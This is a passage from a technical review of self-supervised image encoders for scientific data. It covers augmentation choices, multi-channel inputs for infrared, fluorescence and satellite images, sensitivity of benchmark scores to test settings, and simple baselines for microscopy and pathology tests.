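Kazimi and Sandfeld tried this on two kinds of electron microscope data, pretraining on 10,000 images of each. The first encoders learned from images of cells and were then fine-tuned to sort about 21,000 images of nanostructures and materials into ten classes. The second learned from simulated diffraction patterns, the spots that a crystal produces when it scatters an electron beam, and had to predict the crystal's orientation. A mirrored pattern can belong to a different orientation, so an encoder trained to match a pattern with its mirror image learns to ignore differences in orientation that it will later have to predict. The physics-aligned set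 of augmentations therefore leaves out mirror flips.

The table shows the results after fine-tuning, averaged over three runs, first with photographic augmentations and then with physics-aligned ones. The VICRegL method keeps the numbers in an embedding spread out and uncorrelated.

| Method | Classification accuracy (%) | Orientation error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 66.6 | 10.01 |
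| DINOv2 | 66.7, 76.7 | 9.85, 5.60 |
| VICRegL | 69.8, 73.4 | 9.53, 7.05 |
| I-JEPA | 72.3, 73.4 | 11.49, 10.72 |
| SimCLR | 89.7, 89.4 | 11.06, 9.35 |
| Masked autoencoder | 67.3, 79.1 | 1.86, 1.75 |

DINOv2 gained the most on orientation, as expected from the argument about mirror images. The physics-aligned version was also more robust to blur in the test patterns. At the strongest blur, its error was about 16 degrees, compared with more than 26 for the photographic version.

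The classification results are weaker evidence that physics-aligned augmentations help. Adding random brightness and contrast changes to the photographic set raised DINOv2's accuracy from 66.7% to 77.3%, slightly above its accuracy with the full physics-aligned set. DINOv2's usual recipe for photographs includes such changes in its colour jitter, but the study's photographic set left them out. A more faithful copy of the standard recipe might have closed most of the gap between the two sets.

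Some other results are hard to explain by physics. Adding vertical flips to the photographic set cut accuracy to 31.3%, less than half that of a network without pretraining, even though a flipped image of a nanowire still shows a nanowire. Adding 90-degree rotations lowered accuracy to 57.8% with the photographic set but raised it to 80.4% with a set that had no flips or solarisation. Kazimi and Sandfeld conclude that augmentations interact and that scientists need to test them in combination. Their diffraction set also includes 90-degree rotations, which are not a symmetry of the simulated crystal. They justify this with an experiment that found no harm, but that experiment used the classification task.

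The swings may come from the small training set. With 10,000 images, DINOv2 came close to collapse. The effective rank of its embeddings, roughly the number of independent directions they use, was 1.4 with photographic augmentations and 1.8 with physics-aligned ones. Those values are close to the one-number embedding of the toy example, where the choice of augmentation matters most. SimCLR's embeddings used about 80 to 120 directions, and its classification accuracy barely changed. With frozen encoders and a linear classifier, no method gained more than 1.5 points. The masked autoencoder's large gain in classification is probably chance, because its accuracy with photographic augmentations had a standard deviation of 12.7 points across the three runs.

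### The choice of objective

In both of Kazimi and Sandfeld's tasks, the objective mattered more than the augmentations. SimCLR with the photographic augmentations classified images better than any other method with either set, but it predicted orientation little better than a network without pretraining. The masked autoencoder, which does not match views, had about a third of the orientation error of the best view-matching method, whichever augmentations it used. Kang and colleagues also found no clear winner among four methods on tissue. A field therefore cannot choose an objective from another field's results or from a single task of its own.

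Most developers of tissue encoders have chosen to edit a borrowed objective. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, note that most recent ones use the DINOv2 or DINOv3 framework. The term that Karasikov and colleagues replaced is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from embedding $i$ to its nearest neighbour in a batch of $n$. It keeps the embeddings apart. When two tiles look almost the same, $d_i$ is close to zero, the logarithm becomes extreme and training turns unstable. The replacement measures how crowded the region around each embedding is, using all the others in the batch, so one close pair has less influence. With the original term, and without a filter to remove uninformative tiles, the team's training did not converge. Adding the filter was enough to make it converge, but the score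 on the main benchmark stayed well below what the team reached with the replacement term.

Microsoft, which developed Virchow2 with the company Paige, lists the same replacement among its changes to DINOv2. Virchow2's training also drops the usual crop-and-resize, which enlarges small crops and so changes the apparent size of every nucleus, because size can be a sign of cancer. It shifts the view within a larger piece of tissue instead. *Virchow2* (Zimmermann, 2024) credits field-specific methods, along with more data and a larger model, for the model's performance. Specialists in the same field can disagree about whether an encoder should ignore magnification, and *DaX* takes nearly the opposite approach. Its training varies the magnification continuously from 2.5× to 20× and widens the difference in scale between the views the network must match, so that the encoder links single cells to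 the tissue around them.

### Training with almost no augmentations

Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that hand-designed augmentations become optional with enough data. Their experiments separate two effects of augmentations. Augmentations enlarge the dataset, because the network sees a slightly different image each time, and they enforce invariance, because the network has to give matching outputs for different views of an image.

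The team trained DINOv2 with four recipes, all of which hide patches. The original recipe also crops each view and changes its colours independently. The "shared" recipe applies one random colour change to all views of an image, which enlarges the dataset but does not train the network to ignore colour. The third recipe crops and resizes without changing colours, and the fourth crops without random resizing or colour changes.

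With a ViT-L, the largest encoder in the full comparison, the shared recipe trailed the original on ImageNet by 1.3 points after pretraining on ImageNet's million or so images, by 1.0 with a larger version of ImageNet, and by 0.4 with 142 million web images. At the largest model size, cropping alone reached 83.4%, against 84.4% for the original recipe. The gap was wider on the segmentation benchmark ADE20k, at 43.5 against 45.6 mIoU. Invariance to colour therefore adds little for photographs at scale, though the shared recipe did not remove it completely, since the average similarity between embeddings of altered copies of an image fell only from 0.69 to 0.64.

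The same group took encoders pretrained on the larger ImageNet and measured their accuracy on two remote-sensing tasks and their AUC (in per cent) on four chest X-ray datasets.

| Task | Original | Shared | Crop and resize | Crop only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire risk | 59.0 | 60.8 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| Land use (RESISC45) | 91.9 | 91.6 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| X-rays, MIMIC | 75.3 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 75.5 |
| X-rays, CheXpert | 83.3 | 85.6 | 84.1 | 83.0 |
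| X-rays, VinDr | 80.0 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| X-rays, NIH-14 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 74.2 |

Each of the three reduced recipes beat the original on five of the six tasks, by at most 2.5 points, so enforced invariance can do some harm on scientific images. Its effect on photographs also varies. Cropping alone gained 4.8 points on traffic signs but lost 3.2 on company logos.

These results depend on having a lot of data and the right settings. On the smaller ImageNet, cropping alone reached only 73.5%, while the original recipe passed 80%. With settings tuned for larger datasets, cropping alone reached 46%. For the crop-and-resize recipe, correcting the learning rate alone raised accuracy from 49.6% to 74.2%. A scientific group that copied the settings of a huge training run to a small archive could easily conclude that augmentations are indispensable. Larger networks also suffered more from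 losing augmentations, with a gap of 0.6 points for the two smallest sizes and 1.5 for the largest.

### How far the two sides disagree

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Kazimi and Sandfeld pretrained on only 10,000 images, and Moutakanni and colleagues agree that augmentations matter most when data is scarce. Both studies found that enforcing the wrong invariance can hurt performance. Kazimi and Sandfeld respond by choosing invariances carefully, while Moutakanni and colleagues drop most of them and rely on more data.

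The disagreement is real where an unwanted property is the same in every crop of an image. Crops of a tissue tile share the laboratory's stain and the scanner's signature, and the toy example predicts that an encoder trained with crops alone would retain both. Crops of a photograph also share lighting and colours, but these often help to identify the scene. Moutakanni and colleagues pretrained only on photographs, so their experiments do not test the prediction.

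The best evidence comes from Filiot and colleagues, who fine-tuned ten tissue encoders, without labels, to be less sensitive to scanner and stain. The average PathoROB robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Even Virchow2, which was trained on 3.1 million slides, improved from 0.858 to 0.918. Average scores on ordinary tasks also rose slightly, from 0.398 to 0.411 for the correlation in predicting gene activity and from 54.9 to 56.6 across 63 slide-level tasks. Scale had therefore reduced the scanner and stain information without eliminating it, and removing more of it did not remove useful information on average.

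The same invariance would be a mistake on immunohistochemistry slides, where antibodies colour one chosen protein, usually brown, and the strength of the brown shows roughly how much of the protein is present. *StainNet* is an encoder for such slides, and its strong colour jitter may teach it to ignore part of the measurement. Infrared absorption values raise the same problem. Whether to treat stain as a nuisance or a measurement depends on the scientific question, so researchers cannot settle it by enlarging the training set.

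For claim (d), the evidence so far favours small edits over new methods. Replacing a term in DINOv2's objective clearly helped, as did using augmentations for diffraction that preserved the crystal's orientation. Changes to colour augmentation in pathology usually changed ordinary benchmark scores by a point or less. A group that cannot tell whether colour matters for its future tasks could start with the shared recipe, which enlarges a small dataset without training the encoder to ignore colour. The encoder may then retain more laboratory-specific features, so the group would need to test it on images from other laboratories.

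## Can models built for three colour channels use measurements with many?

Better augmentations don't help when a scientist's images don't fit the network's input. Most encoders in use take only red, green and blue channels. An infrared microscope or a satellite may record ten or more bands, and a fluorescence microscope records one channel for each stain the biologist has chosen. A scientist can keep three channels and discard the rest, widen the network's first layer, or pass the channels through the network one at a time. If none of these makes good use of the extra measurements, claim (d), that no field-specific design is needed, is false for these instruments.

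### More information, lower accuracy

Oh and colleagues base their argument about survival bias on a single infrared case, which they designed as a controlled comparison. They imaged 51 thin sections of prostate tissue in ten infrared bands, then stained the same sections with H&E and scanned them in colour. Infrared imaging leaves tissue intact, so both images show the same cells. For each kind of image, they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to decide whether a tile contains tumour and averaged the results over 15 random training and test splits of the 14 patients.

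| Input | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained image | 90.1 | 83.9 | 0.908 |
| Infrared, ten bands | 87.6 | 76.4 | 0.830 |
| Infrared, each tile reduced to its average spectrum | 82.6 | 76.0 | – |
| Stained image computed from the infrared one | 89.5 | 83.2 | 0.894 |

About 69% of the tiles contain no tumour, so a program that always answered "no tumour" would come within about seven percentage points of the infrared network's accuracy.

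The third row shows that the infrared network relied mainly on spectra and made little use of spatial patterns, although it was designed to recognise them. The team averaged neighbouring pixels over larger and larger blocks, retraining the network each time, until every tile was one uniform patch. The infrared network lost less than half a point of test accuracy, while the stained-image network lost over 20 points under the same treatment. The infrared networks trained with full spatial detail and with none gave the same answer on 84% of test tiles.

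The fourth row is a control for the possibility that infrared images contain less information useful for finding tumours, because of poor resolution or badly chosen bands. The team trained a second network to turn an infrared image into an imitation of the stained one, a technique called virtual staining. This network cannot add facts about a particular tile that its infrared image lacks. A classifier trained on the imitations reached 83.2%, almost level with real stains, so the infrared images must have contained most of the information the classifier needed.

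### Why the infrared network ignored shape

Oh and colleagues blame simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn easy patterns before complicated ones. The loss function helps to explain how this could stop a network from learning shapes. With the usual classification loss, the correction that one training tile applies to the network's output is proportional to

$$p-y$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of tumour and $y$ is 1 for a tumour tile and 0 otherwise. A tumour tile that the network already scores at 0.95 contributes a correction of size 0.05. One scored at 0.6 contributes 0.4, eight times as much. In infrared images, the average spectrum is enough to classify 82.6% of the training tiles, so once the network has learned it, most tiles contribute very little. Small adjustments to the spectral rule can fit some of the others, and these adjustments don't carry over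 to new patients. In a stained image, the average colour is a much poorer guide, so large errors persist until the network learns the shapes of glands and nuclei.

This account is a hypothesis, but several results fit it. On tiles that were hard to learn, the stained-image network relied less on colour and more on texture, while the infrared network kept relying on the spectrum. When the team trained networks on one infrared band at a time, the bands most informative on average produced the networks least sensitive to fine detail. The number of channels does not seem to be the cause, since compressing the ten bands to three lowered accuracy further, to between 68.5% and 74.3% depending on the method.

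Nineteen standard remedies, including colour jitter, newer architectures and a method that doubles the weight of tiles an earlier network got wrong, did not close the gap, leaving accuracy between 76.5% and 80.4%. The best result, 84.7%, came from encoding the infrared image and its virtual stain separately and joining the embeddings at the end. That is nominally higher than the accuracy with real stains, but the 95% intervals extend four to eight points on either side, and every split reuses the same 14 patients. Accuracy could probably improve further, because about 6% of the tiles were classified correctly only by the infrared network.

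The virtual-staining control shows more clearly that the infrared images contain the information than why the classifier failed to use it. The network that produced the virtual stains learned from paired images, so it had a correct colour for every pixel, whereas the infrared classifier had one yes-or-no label per tile. Oh and colleagues also cite another study of infrared prostate images in which spatial context did help, and every pixel in that study had a label. The problem may therefore be a shortage of detailed training targets, which affects infrared images more because a model can rely on their spectra instead of learning spatial features.

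That matters for pretrained encoders, which Oh and colleagues did not test on the infrared bands. In their closest experiment, they took the classifier trained on virtual stains, widened its first layer to ten channels and fine-tuned it on infrared images. It reached 78.3%, only two points better than training from scratch. The effect of self-supervised pretraining could depend on the method. A masked autoencoder must predict every hidden pixel, which might push it towards spatial structure. An encoder trained to match two crops of a tile could rely largely on their shared average spectrum, for the same reason that strong staining can crowd out cell shape. Nobody has yet tried either kind of pretraining on the prostate images, and we would learn more about foundation models from that experiment than from the original comparison.

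### Encoding channels together or one at a time

In fluorescence microscopy, the problem is instead that channels differ between collections, because each laboratory stains the structures it studies. One collection may have two channels and another five, and the green channel may show the cell's skeleton in one and a protein of interest in another. A network with a fixed input layer can learn from only one of these collections at a time.

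De Lorenci, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Channel-Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning*, compared ways around this. Joint encoding, which they tested with a design called Channel-ViT, cuts every channel into its own patches and feeds all of them to one transformer. Each patch embedding $h$ receives a code $p$ for its position and a code $c$ for its channel, so patch $i$ of channel $k$ enters as

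$$h_{k,i}+p_i+c_k$$

and every patch can exchange information with every other, in any channel. Separate encoding, which they call a "bag of channels", treats each channel as a grey image. One network encodes the channels in turn, and the user joins the resulting embeddings end to end. With DINOv2's training method, the result is DINO-BoC.

There were two good reasons to expect joint encoding to work better than separate encoding. First, separate encoding can lose information about where structures in different channels lie relative to each other. Suppose a nucleus lies on the left side of a cell and a protein lies either on the left, inside the nucleus, or on the right, outside it. The two possible protein images are mirror images of each other. The training included random flips, so an encoder that had fully learned to ignore them would give both images the same embedding, and no later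 step could tell whether the protein was in the nucleus. Real encoders ignore flips only partly, and a protein inside a nucleus often has a recognisable outline, so less is lost in practice. Second, earlier studies had reported that joint encoding worked better, though mostly on smaller and less varied datasets.

De Lorenci and colleagues pretrained ViT-L encoders on 7.7 million microscope images from five collections with two to five channels each, and every method processed the same amount of data. They also tested an intermediate design, in which patches exchange information only within their own channel and a single summary embedding then combines the channels. The table gives scores for frozen encoders with a linear classifier. The last column is for encoders trained only on images with the same channels as the test images, which cannot be used on images with other channels.

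| Task | Joint | Intermediate | Separate | Fixed channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where a protein is in the cell (F1) | 57.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 65.0 |
| Type of cell (F1) | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 89.3 |
| Which drug or genetic change the cells received (accuracy) | 39.4 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Stage of cell division (F1) | 87.2 | 91.0 | 90.5 | 82.3 |

Separate encoding beat joint encoding on every task, including protein location, the task that seems to need joint encoding most. It also took less computation. Attention compares every patch with every other, so for an image with $K$ channels of $N$ patches, joint encoding makes $(KN)^2$ comparisons per layer and separate encoding makes $KN^2$, a fivefold difference with five channels. In practice, both trained for about two days, but separate encoding used a quarter as many computers.

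It also accepts channels that were never in its training data. The collection for the drug task has three extra channels, taken with ordinary transmitted light, which none of the encoders saw in pretraining. Adding them raised DINO-BoC's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.6%. Channel-ViT could not use them because it had no code for a sixth channel.

It is less clear why separate encoding works better. De Lorenci and colleagues suggest that learning relations between channels ties an encoder to the channel sets it has seen. In a test that supports this, they removed two of the four channels from half the images in one collection. A jointly trained encoder then placed the two halves in separate clusters, so that images of the same thing were no longer near each other. The drug task also supports the explanation, because joint encoding did better when the channels stayed the same. When they pretrained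 and tested on that task's images alone, joint encoding scored 53.4% and separate encoding 41.3%. The 53.4% is also higher than any frozen encoder reached after pretraining on the 7.7 million mixed images. A company that uses the same five stains in every experiment would do better with a joint encoder trained on its own images than with the general-purpose model.

Protein location is a partial exception even in the mixed setting. On a benchmark with unfamiliar cell lines and protein locations, joint encoding scored 55.6 with a nearest-neighbour classifier, against 43.0 for separate encoding. With a linear classifier, which can combine information from several channels, the scores were much closer, at 76.7 and 74.9. The separate embeddings therefore kept most of the information the task needs, but simple distances between images don't capture it well.

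The method transferred to aerial and satellite images without changes, though the extra channels did not help there. The task was to identify sources of methane, such as landfills and cattle feedlots. After pretraining on 85,000 images, DINO-BoC scored 78.1 using four channels of aerial photography together with radar and lower-resolution satellite bands, against 64.4 for joint encoding. The same encoder scored 81.3 with the four aerial channels alone. Early mixing of colours also made little difference on ImageNet photographs, where encoding red, green and blue separately reached 82.8%, against 83.1% for the usual joint encoding with the same number of training steps.

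None of these tests resembles the infrared case. In a fluorescence image, each channel shows a different structure, usually with a shape worth encoding on its own. In an infrared image or a satellite image with many bands, much of the information is in how the bands compare at a single point. Encoding each band separately would probably do worse there. The methane result is consistent with that, but it comes from one dataset, and the added bands also had much lower resolution.

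### Satellite images with all their bands

In *geo-eval-harness*, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) used one shared program to evaluate 100 models on six satellite image classification datasets, and several dozen of them on 14 segmentation datasets. Of the 100 models, 45 were trained on satellite or aerial images, 53 were trained on natural images, and two were untrained baselines.

Web-image encoders perform well on colour images. With a linear classifier, DOFA had the best average rank over the six datasets, 3.8, and DINOv3 came second with 4.4. DOFA is a satellite model that adapts its input layer to each band's wavelength. The top five models' average scores were within 1.2 points of each other.

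The results differ on four of those datasets that also record non-visible bands. OlmoEarth, a satellite model, averaged 78.4 when it received every band. DINOv3-SAT, the satellite-trained version of DINOv3, had the best score from colour alone, 75.8. The best web-image encoder, the web-trained DINOv3, averaged 75.0. OlmoEarth's lead of 3.4 points over it is useful but hardly decisive.

The extra bands contain useful information, since even untrained baselines improve with them. On the four datasets, the average for a baseline that passes the image through random filters rises from 54 with three colours to 65.5 with all bands. A baseline that only computes simple statistics for each band rises from 46 to 62. To give the extra bands to the frozen, pretrained web encoders, the program widened their first layer by reusing the weights for red, green and blue, so the networks processed shortwave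 infrared as if it were visible colour. Of the 53 natural-image models, 49 got worse, with a median loss of two points, and DINOv3 fell from 75.0 to 69.7.

The gaps are larger for segmentation, in both directions. For these tests, the team adapted each encoder with LoRA and trained a decoder on top. On multispectral datasets, they gave the web-image models only the colour bands. The scores are mIoU.

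| Task | Imagery | DINOv3, web images | OlmoEarth v1.2 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | Sentinel-2 satellite | 76.3 | 88.8 |
| Burn scars | Landsat and Sentinel-2 | 89.7 | 92.4 |
| Farm fields | Sentinel-2 | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| Buildings | WorldView satellite | 88.5 | 86.0 |
| Land cover, FLAIR #2 | Aerial | 56.3 | 45.7 |
| Land cover, LoveDA | Aerial | 52.7 | 43.4 |
| Glacier zones | Radar | 70.3 | 54.2 |

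Floodwater can look brown or green from above, like the land around it, but water absorbs nearly all shortwave infrared light and so appears black in those bands. On this dataset, every satellite model that could take the extra bands scored at least 83.8, and no colour-only model scored above 77.9. DINOv3 has the better average rank over all 14 datasets, 6.0 against 14.3, mostly because many of them consist of detailed aerial, satellite or radar images. That average is a poor guide to choosing a model for flood mapping.

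A second benchmark, *GEO-Bench-2* (Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025), reaches much the same conclusion. Simumba and colleagues fully fine-tuned 14 models on 19 datasets and ranked them separately for each kind of task. Three satellite models, TerraMind, Prithvi and Clay, led on tasks that need non-visible bands. Their lead over fine-tuned ConvNeXt networks pretrained on photographs was often small, though it reached about ten per cent on crops and burn scars. On images finer than ten metres per pixel, DINOv3-SAT came first, followed by two networks pretrained on photographs. Simumba and colleagues also recall that, even with seven billion parameters, the colour-only DINOv3 could not beat a Prithvi model a tenth of its size at classifying crops.

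### Bands that the model has not seen

New satellites carry new sensors, but most labelled images come from old ones. In *GeoCrossBench*, Tamazyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of 13 models on one set of bands and tested it on the same set, on a set with no bands in common, or on the original set with bands added. In the hardest test, a model fine-tuned on colour images was tested on radar without further training.

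The best average score was 61.30 with matching bands and 22.75 with none in common. These averages combine accuracy with overlap measures, so only the size of the drop is informative. The drop is unsurprising for most of the models, because an ordinary network applies the weights it learned for red, green and blue to whatever bands are in those positions, and the benchmark filled any empty position with zeros. With bands added, the best average was 56.19, from a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels. This was lower than the best average without them, although extra bands could in principle only help. A user whose new satellite has extra bands would probably do better to discard them until there are labels to retrain with.

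Some satellite models try to avoid this by computing their input weights from the physics of each band. Sánchez-Andrade Nuño, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Clay v1.5*, describe one such design. An ordinary first layer has a fixed set of weights for each channel. Clay has a small network that takes the list of wavelengths $\lambda$ and produces the weights, so that a patch with channels $x_1, x_2, \dots$ becomes

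$$z=b(\lambda)+\sum_{c}W_c(\lambda)\,x_c$$

If a new satellite's red band is centred at a slightly different wavelength, the weights for that band shift slightly too. The method also works to some extent for wavelengths absent from the training data. Sentinel-3, which records 21 bands, was not among Clay's seven training sources. On a land-cover task with Sentinel-3 images, Clay scored 71.6 mAP, compared with 69.1 for DINOv2 and 76.4 for Panopticon, another model that receives information about each band. On biomass estimation, Clay's $R^2$ was 0.538, compared with 0.451 for DINOv2 and 0.594 for OlmoEarth.

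These tests, run by the developers themselves, show a modest benefit from knowing the wavelengths. But DOFA, the first model to generate its weights this way, lost 1.8 points in Lehmann and colleagues' comparison when it received all the bands. The method also doesn't suit every instrument. Radar wavelengths are thousands of times longer than those of light, so Clay's developers assigned the two radar channels made-up values of 3.5 and 4.0 micrometres. In fluorescence microscopy, the wavelength identifies the dye but not what it labels, because a biologist can attach the same dye to almost anything. An input layer that works for satellite images can therefore be useless for cells. This is one reason the bag of channels, which doesn't use wavelengths, may transfer more easily between fields.

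### How far the test settings move the scores

Small differences in score between satellite encoders deserve little trust. Lehmann and colleagues cite an audit of 152 papers that found 47 combinations of model, dataset and test procedure for which published scores differed by at least five points. For 18 of those, the gap was ten points or more. They then changed one choice at a time and measured the effect on the score, which the table gives in points.

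| Change in the test | Average effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier instead of nearest-neighbour | +15.3 | −4.3 to +37.0 |
| Normalising with the model's pretraining statistics instead of the dataset's | +1.8 | −14.7 to +37.5 |
| Tuning the classifier's penalty on large weights instead of using the default | +1.6 | −0.8 to +7.8 |
| Whole-image embedding instead of the average of patch embeddings, linear classifier | −0.6 | −7.3 to +3.5 |
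| The same, nearest-neighbour classifier | +4.4 | −1.6 to +21.1 |

A choice that raised every model's score equally would be harmless, but these choices also reorder the models. Lehmann and colleagues measure the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$,

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

which is 1 for identical rankings. Between the linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers it was 0.60, so about one pair of models in five changed places. Panopticon had an average rank of 5.9 with nearest neighbours and 13.1 with a linear classifier. For any two of the ten best classification models, the 95% confidence intervals on a single dataset overlapped 73% of the time. Overlap does not prove that two models are equal, but it does make most claims of a new leader premature.

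Normalisation causes the most extreme cases because scientific images come in many units. Some datasets store the fraction of light reflected, and others store that fraction multiplied by 10,000. One satellite model scored 59.4 on RESISC45, a set of aerial scenes, when the images were normalised with the dataset's statistics, and 80.4 with the model's own. Another dataset used −9999 to mark missing radar values. Only four images contain the marker, but including it in the statistics would have shrunk every normal value in that channel by a factor of 29. People who work with photographs rarely encounter these errors, and a frozen encoder produces no warning when they occur.

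### The two records of DINOv3-SAT

In the matched-pair study, DINOv3-SAT did worse than the web-trained DINOv3 on all five datasets. In Lehmann and colleagues' comparison, it ranked fourth of 100 on colour classification and second of 34 on segmentation. Simumba and colleagues ranked it first on high-resolution images but only tenth of 14 on their balanced core set.

The contradiction is smaller than the ranks suggest. In Lehmann and colleagues' main comparisons, the web-trained model is ahead, with an average rank (lower is better) of 4.4 against 5.2 for colour classification with a linear classifier and 6.0 against 6.9 for segmentation. The satellite version leads with a nearest-neighbour classifier and when both models receive all the bands. On colour images, which the matched-pair study used, the two studies differ mainly in the size of the gap. On RESISC45, which both used, the satellite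 version trailed by 4.0 points in Lehmann and colleagues' study and by 12.4 in the matched-pair study.

The two studies tested that dataset differently in at least three ways. The matched-pair study fitted its classifiers on 10% of the images, while Lehmann and colleagues used 80%, and DINOv3-SAT's deficit is known to shrink as labels increase. The matched-pair study used the whole-image embedding, while Lehmann and colleagues averaged the patch embeddings, which had already helped DINOv3-SAT on UC Merced. The matched-pair study normalised images with each encoder's pretraining statistics, while Lehmann and colleagues used the dataset's statistics. The choice of tasks matters too, because the matched-pair study tested only scene classification, with many scenes defined by one small man-made object, whereas most of the later tests require a label for every pixel.

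Any of these could explain the difference, and nobody has established which one does. The number of labels and the choice of embedding are the most likely explanations, since each has already changed this model's scores substantially. Both encoders are free to download, so anyone could find out by running them on RESISC45 and UC Merced and changing these settings one at a time.

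## Do good scores show that the science has been learned?

A benchmark score can hold up under every change of settings and still measure the wrong thing. If drug-treated cells are dimmer than untreated ones, an encoder that records only brightness will sort them well, and its score will look like evidence that it has learned cell biology. One way to check for this is to run a program that has learned no biology on the same test. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* did this with images of cultured cells and stained tissue, the two most common kinds of microscope image. On several popular tests, these programs scored about as well as foundation models.

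### Baselines without any biology

The crudest baseline records the mean, standard deviation and skewness (lopsidedness) of the pixel values in each channel. For a six-channel image that makes 18 numbers, none of which depends on how the pixels are arranged.

Another baseline is an untrained network with random weights. A random filter still responds more strongly to some textures than to others, so images that look alike tend to get similar embeddings. The team used untrained ResNets and vision transformers, as well as a single layer of random filters followed by averaging. Any score such a network gets must come from its architecture and the images.

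For tissue, the team also measured how much cell positions alone can predict. A segmentation program located every cell nucleus, and the team drew lines from each nucleus to its five nearest neighbours, turning each stained tile into a black-and-white web. The web keeps the crowding and layering of the cells but discards their colour, texture and shape. An even simpler baseline uses only the number of cells.

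### Matching genes and compounds

The tests on cultured cells use Cell Painting, a standard method that stains several parts of the cell with fluorescent dyes and images the cells in five or six channels. Researchers switch off a gene or add a compound and look for changes in the cells. They assume that treatments acting on the same biological process change cells in similar ways.

In the gene test, RxRx3-core, researchers switched off 736 genes one at a time. They combined the embeddings of ten images per gene into a profile, compared all 270,000 or so pairs of profiles, and kept the 5% that were most similar. The score is the share of gene pairs already linked in the literature that fall within that 5%, so random guessing gives 0.05.

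| Method | Recall |
|---|---|
| Pixel statistics | 0.16 |
| CellProfiler (hand-designed measurements of cells) | 0.17 |
| Untrained ViT-L | 0.19 |
| OpenPhenom (public encoder pretrained on cell images) | 0.20 |

Scores varied by up to 0.02 across three subsets of the data, so the untrained network and OpenPhenom are effectively tied. Pretrained and untrained vision transformers also ranked the gene pairs in much the same order, which suggests both rely on the same signal.

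The average hides wide differences between the five databases of known links. An untrained ViT-S averaged 0.32 and 0.36 on the two that list protein complexes, but only 0.05 and 0.04 on Reactome and SIGNOR, which list pathways and signalling links. One possible reason is that switching off any part of an essential complex kills or slows the cells, and images with fewer cells are easy to recognise even for a model that has learned no biology. The study did not test this explanation, but it cites work by Seal and colleagues showing that cell counts often predict the results of drug benchmarks well.

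The team also tested embeddings from four depths in each network. The accuracy of trained networks on ImageNet rose steadily with depth, as expected if later layers combine edges and textures into objects. But scores on the gene test stayed flat or fell with depth, so the later layers did not help in relating genes.

Compound retrieval gave a more encouraging result. The JUMP-CP dataset comes from many laboratories, and every plate of compounds includes the same eight as controls. The test used plates from seven laboratories, and ranked all the other compound profiles by their similarity to each one in turn. Chance gives a mean average precision of 0.125. A single untrained layer reached about 0.34, but pretrained models consistently did better. Some compounds were unrecognisable to every model, probably because they hardly change the cells. Untrained networks recognised others as well as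 trained ones did, and at least one compound was recognisable only with pretraining. OpenPhenom's scores also tended to improve with depth on this task, while those of web-image encoders levelled off or declined.

A further test used 86 compounds, grouped into 43 pairs that each share a mechanism of action. The table shows the percentage of pairs of wells whose profiles were more alike than 95% of random pairs, so the value expected by chance is 5%.

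| Method | Same compound | Different compound, same mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel statistics | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| Untrained single layer | 30.5 | 12.8 |
| ViT-L pretrained on photographs | 36.8 | 12.3 |
| OpenPhenom | 37.8 | 11.4 |

Pretraining helped with recognising a compound that the test had already included in another well, but not with recognising a new compound that works the same way, which is what a drug company would want.

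### How much does counting cells explain?

For tissue, the team used HEST-1k, which pairs stained tiles with measurements of gene activity at the same spot. The task is to predict the activity of 50 genes, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured values. The scores below come from a version in which the team merged neighbouring spots so that each tile shows more of the tissue's layout. Each is the best score among models of that kind.

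| Input or encoder | Kidney | Prostate | Skin | Colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Number of cells | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Positions of cells | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Web-image encoder | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Tissue encoder | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

Tissue encoders scored highest on all four cancers, and on this benchmark performance did improve with depth. These encoders have clearly learned something about tissue, but how much is harder to say. Their score of 0.37 on kidney cancer, where counting cells is nearly useless, is a stronger achievement than their 0.49 on prostate cancer, where counting cells gives 0.37. Cell positions also predicted some individual genes well that H-optimus-1, a leading tissue encoder, failed to predict. The prostate, skin and colon data each come from only two patients, so these results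 call for some caution.

On BRACS, a breast cancer benchmark, the ranking of H-optimus-1 and simple measurements of the nuclei changed with the size of the pieces cut from each tissue region. With pieces 448 pixels wide, the measurements scored an F1 of 57.0 and H-optimus-1 scored 48.2. With pieces 896 pixels wide, H-optimus-1 scored 75.7 and the measurements scored 58.0. Using the wider pieces also excluded small regions, so the two tests did not use the same images.

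### Batch effects

Even if baselines score low, an encoder can score well by recognising how a laboratory made the image instead of learning the science. Biologists prepare cells in batches, and plates from the same batch share a staining strength, cell density and microscope setting. A well's position on its plate can also affect the cells. If a treatment always occupies the same well, or appears in only one batch, an encoder can match its images without recording any effect of the treatment. The experimental batch can usually be identified from the embeddings of Recursion's ViT-G, so this shortcut is available to that model.

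Careful designs reduce the problem. Plates in JUMP-CP include untreated wells, which the team used to correct for differences between batches before comparing compounds. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* did not measure how much batch effects inflate microscopy scores, and notes that nobody has yet done so with controlled benchmarks. Pathology is further ahead because tissue collections usually record which hospital supplied each slide.

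### Hospitals in the embedding

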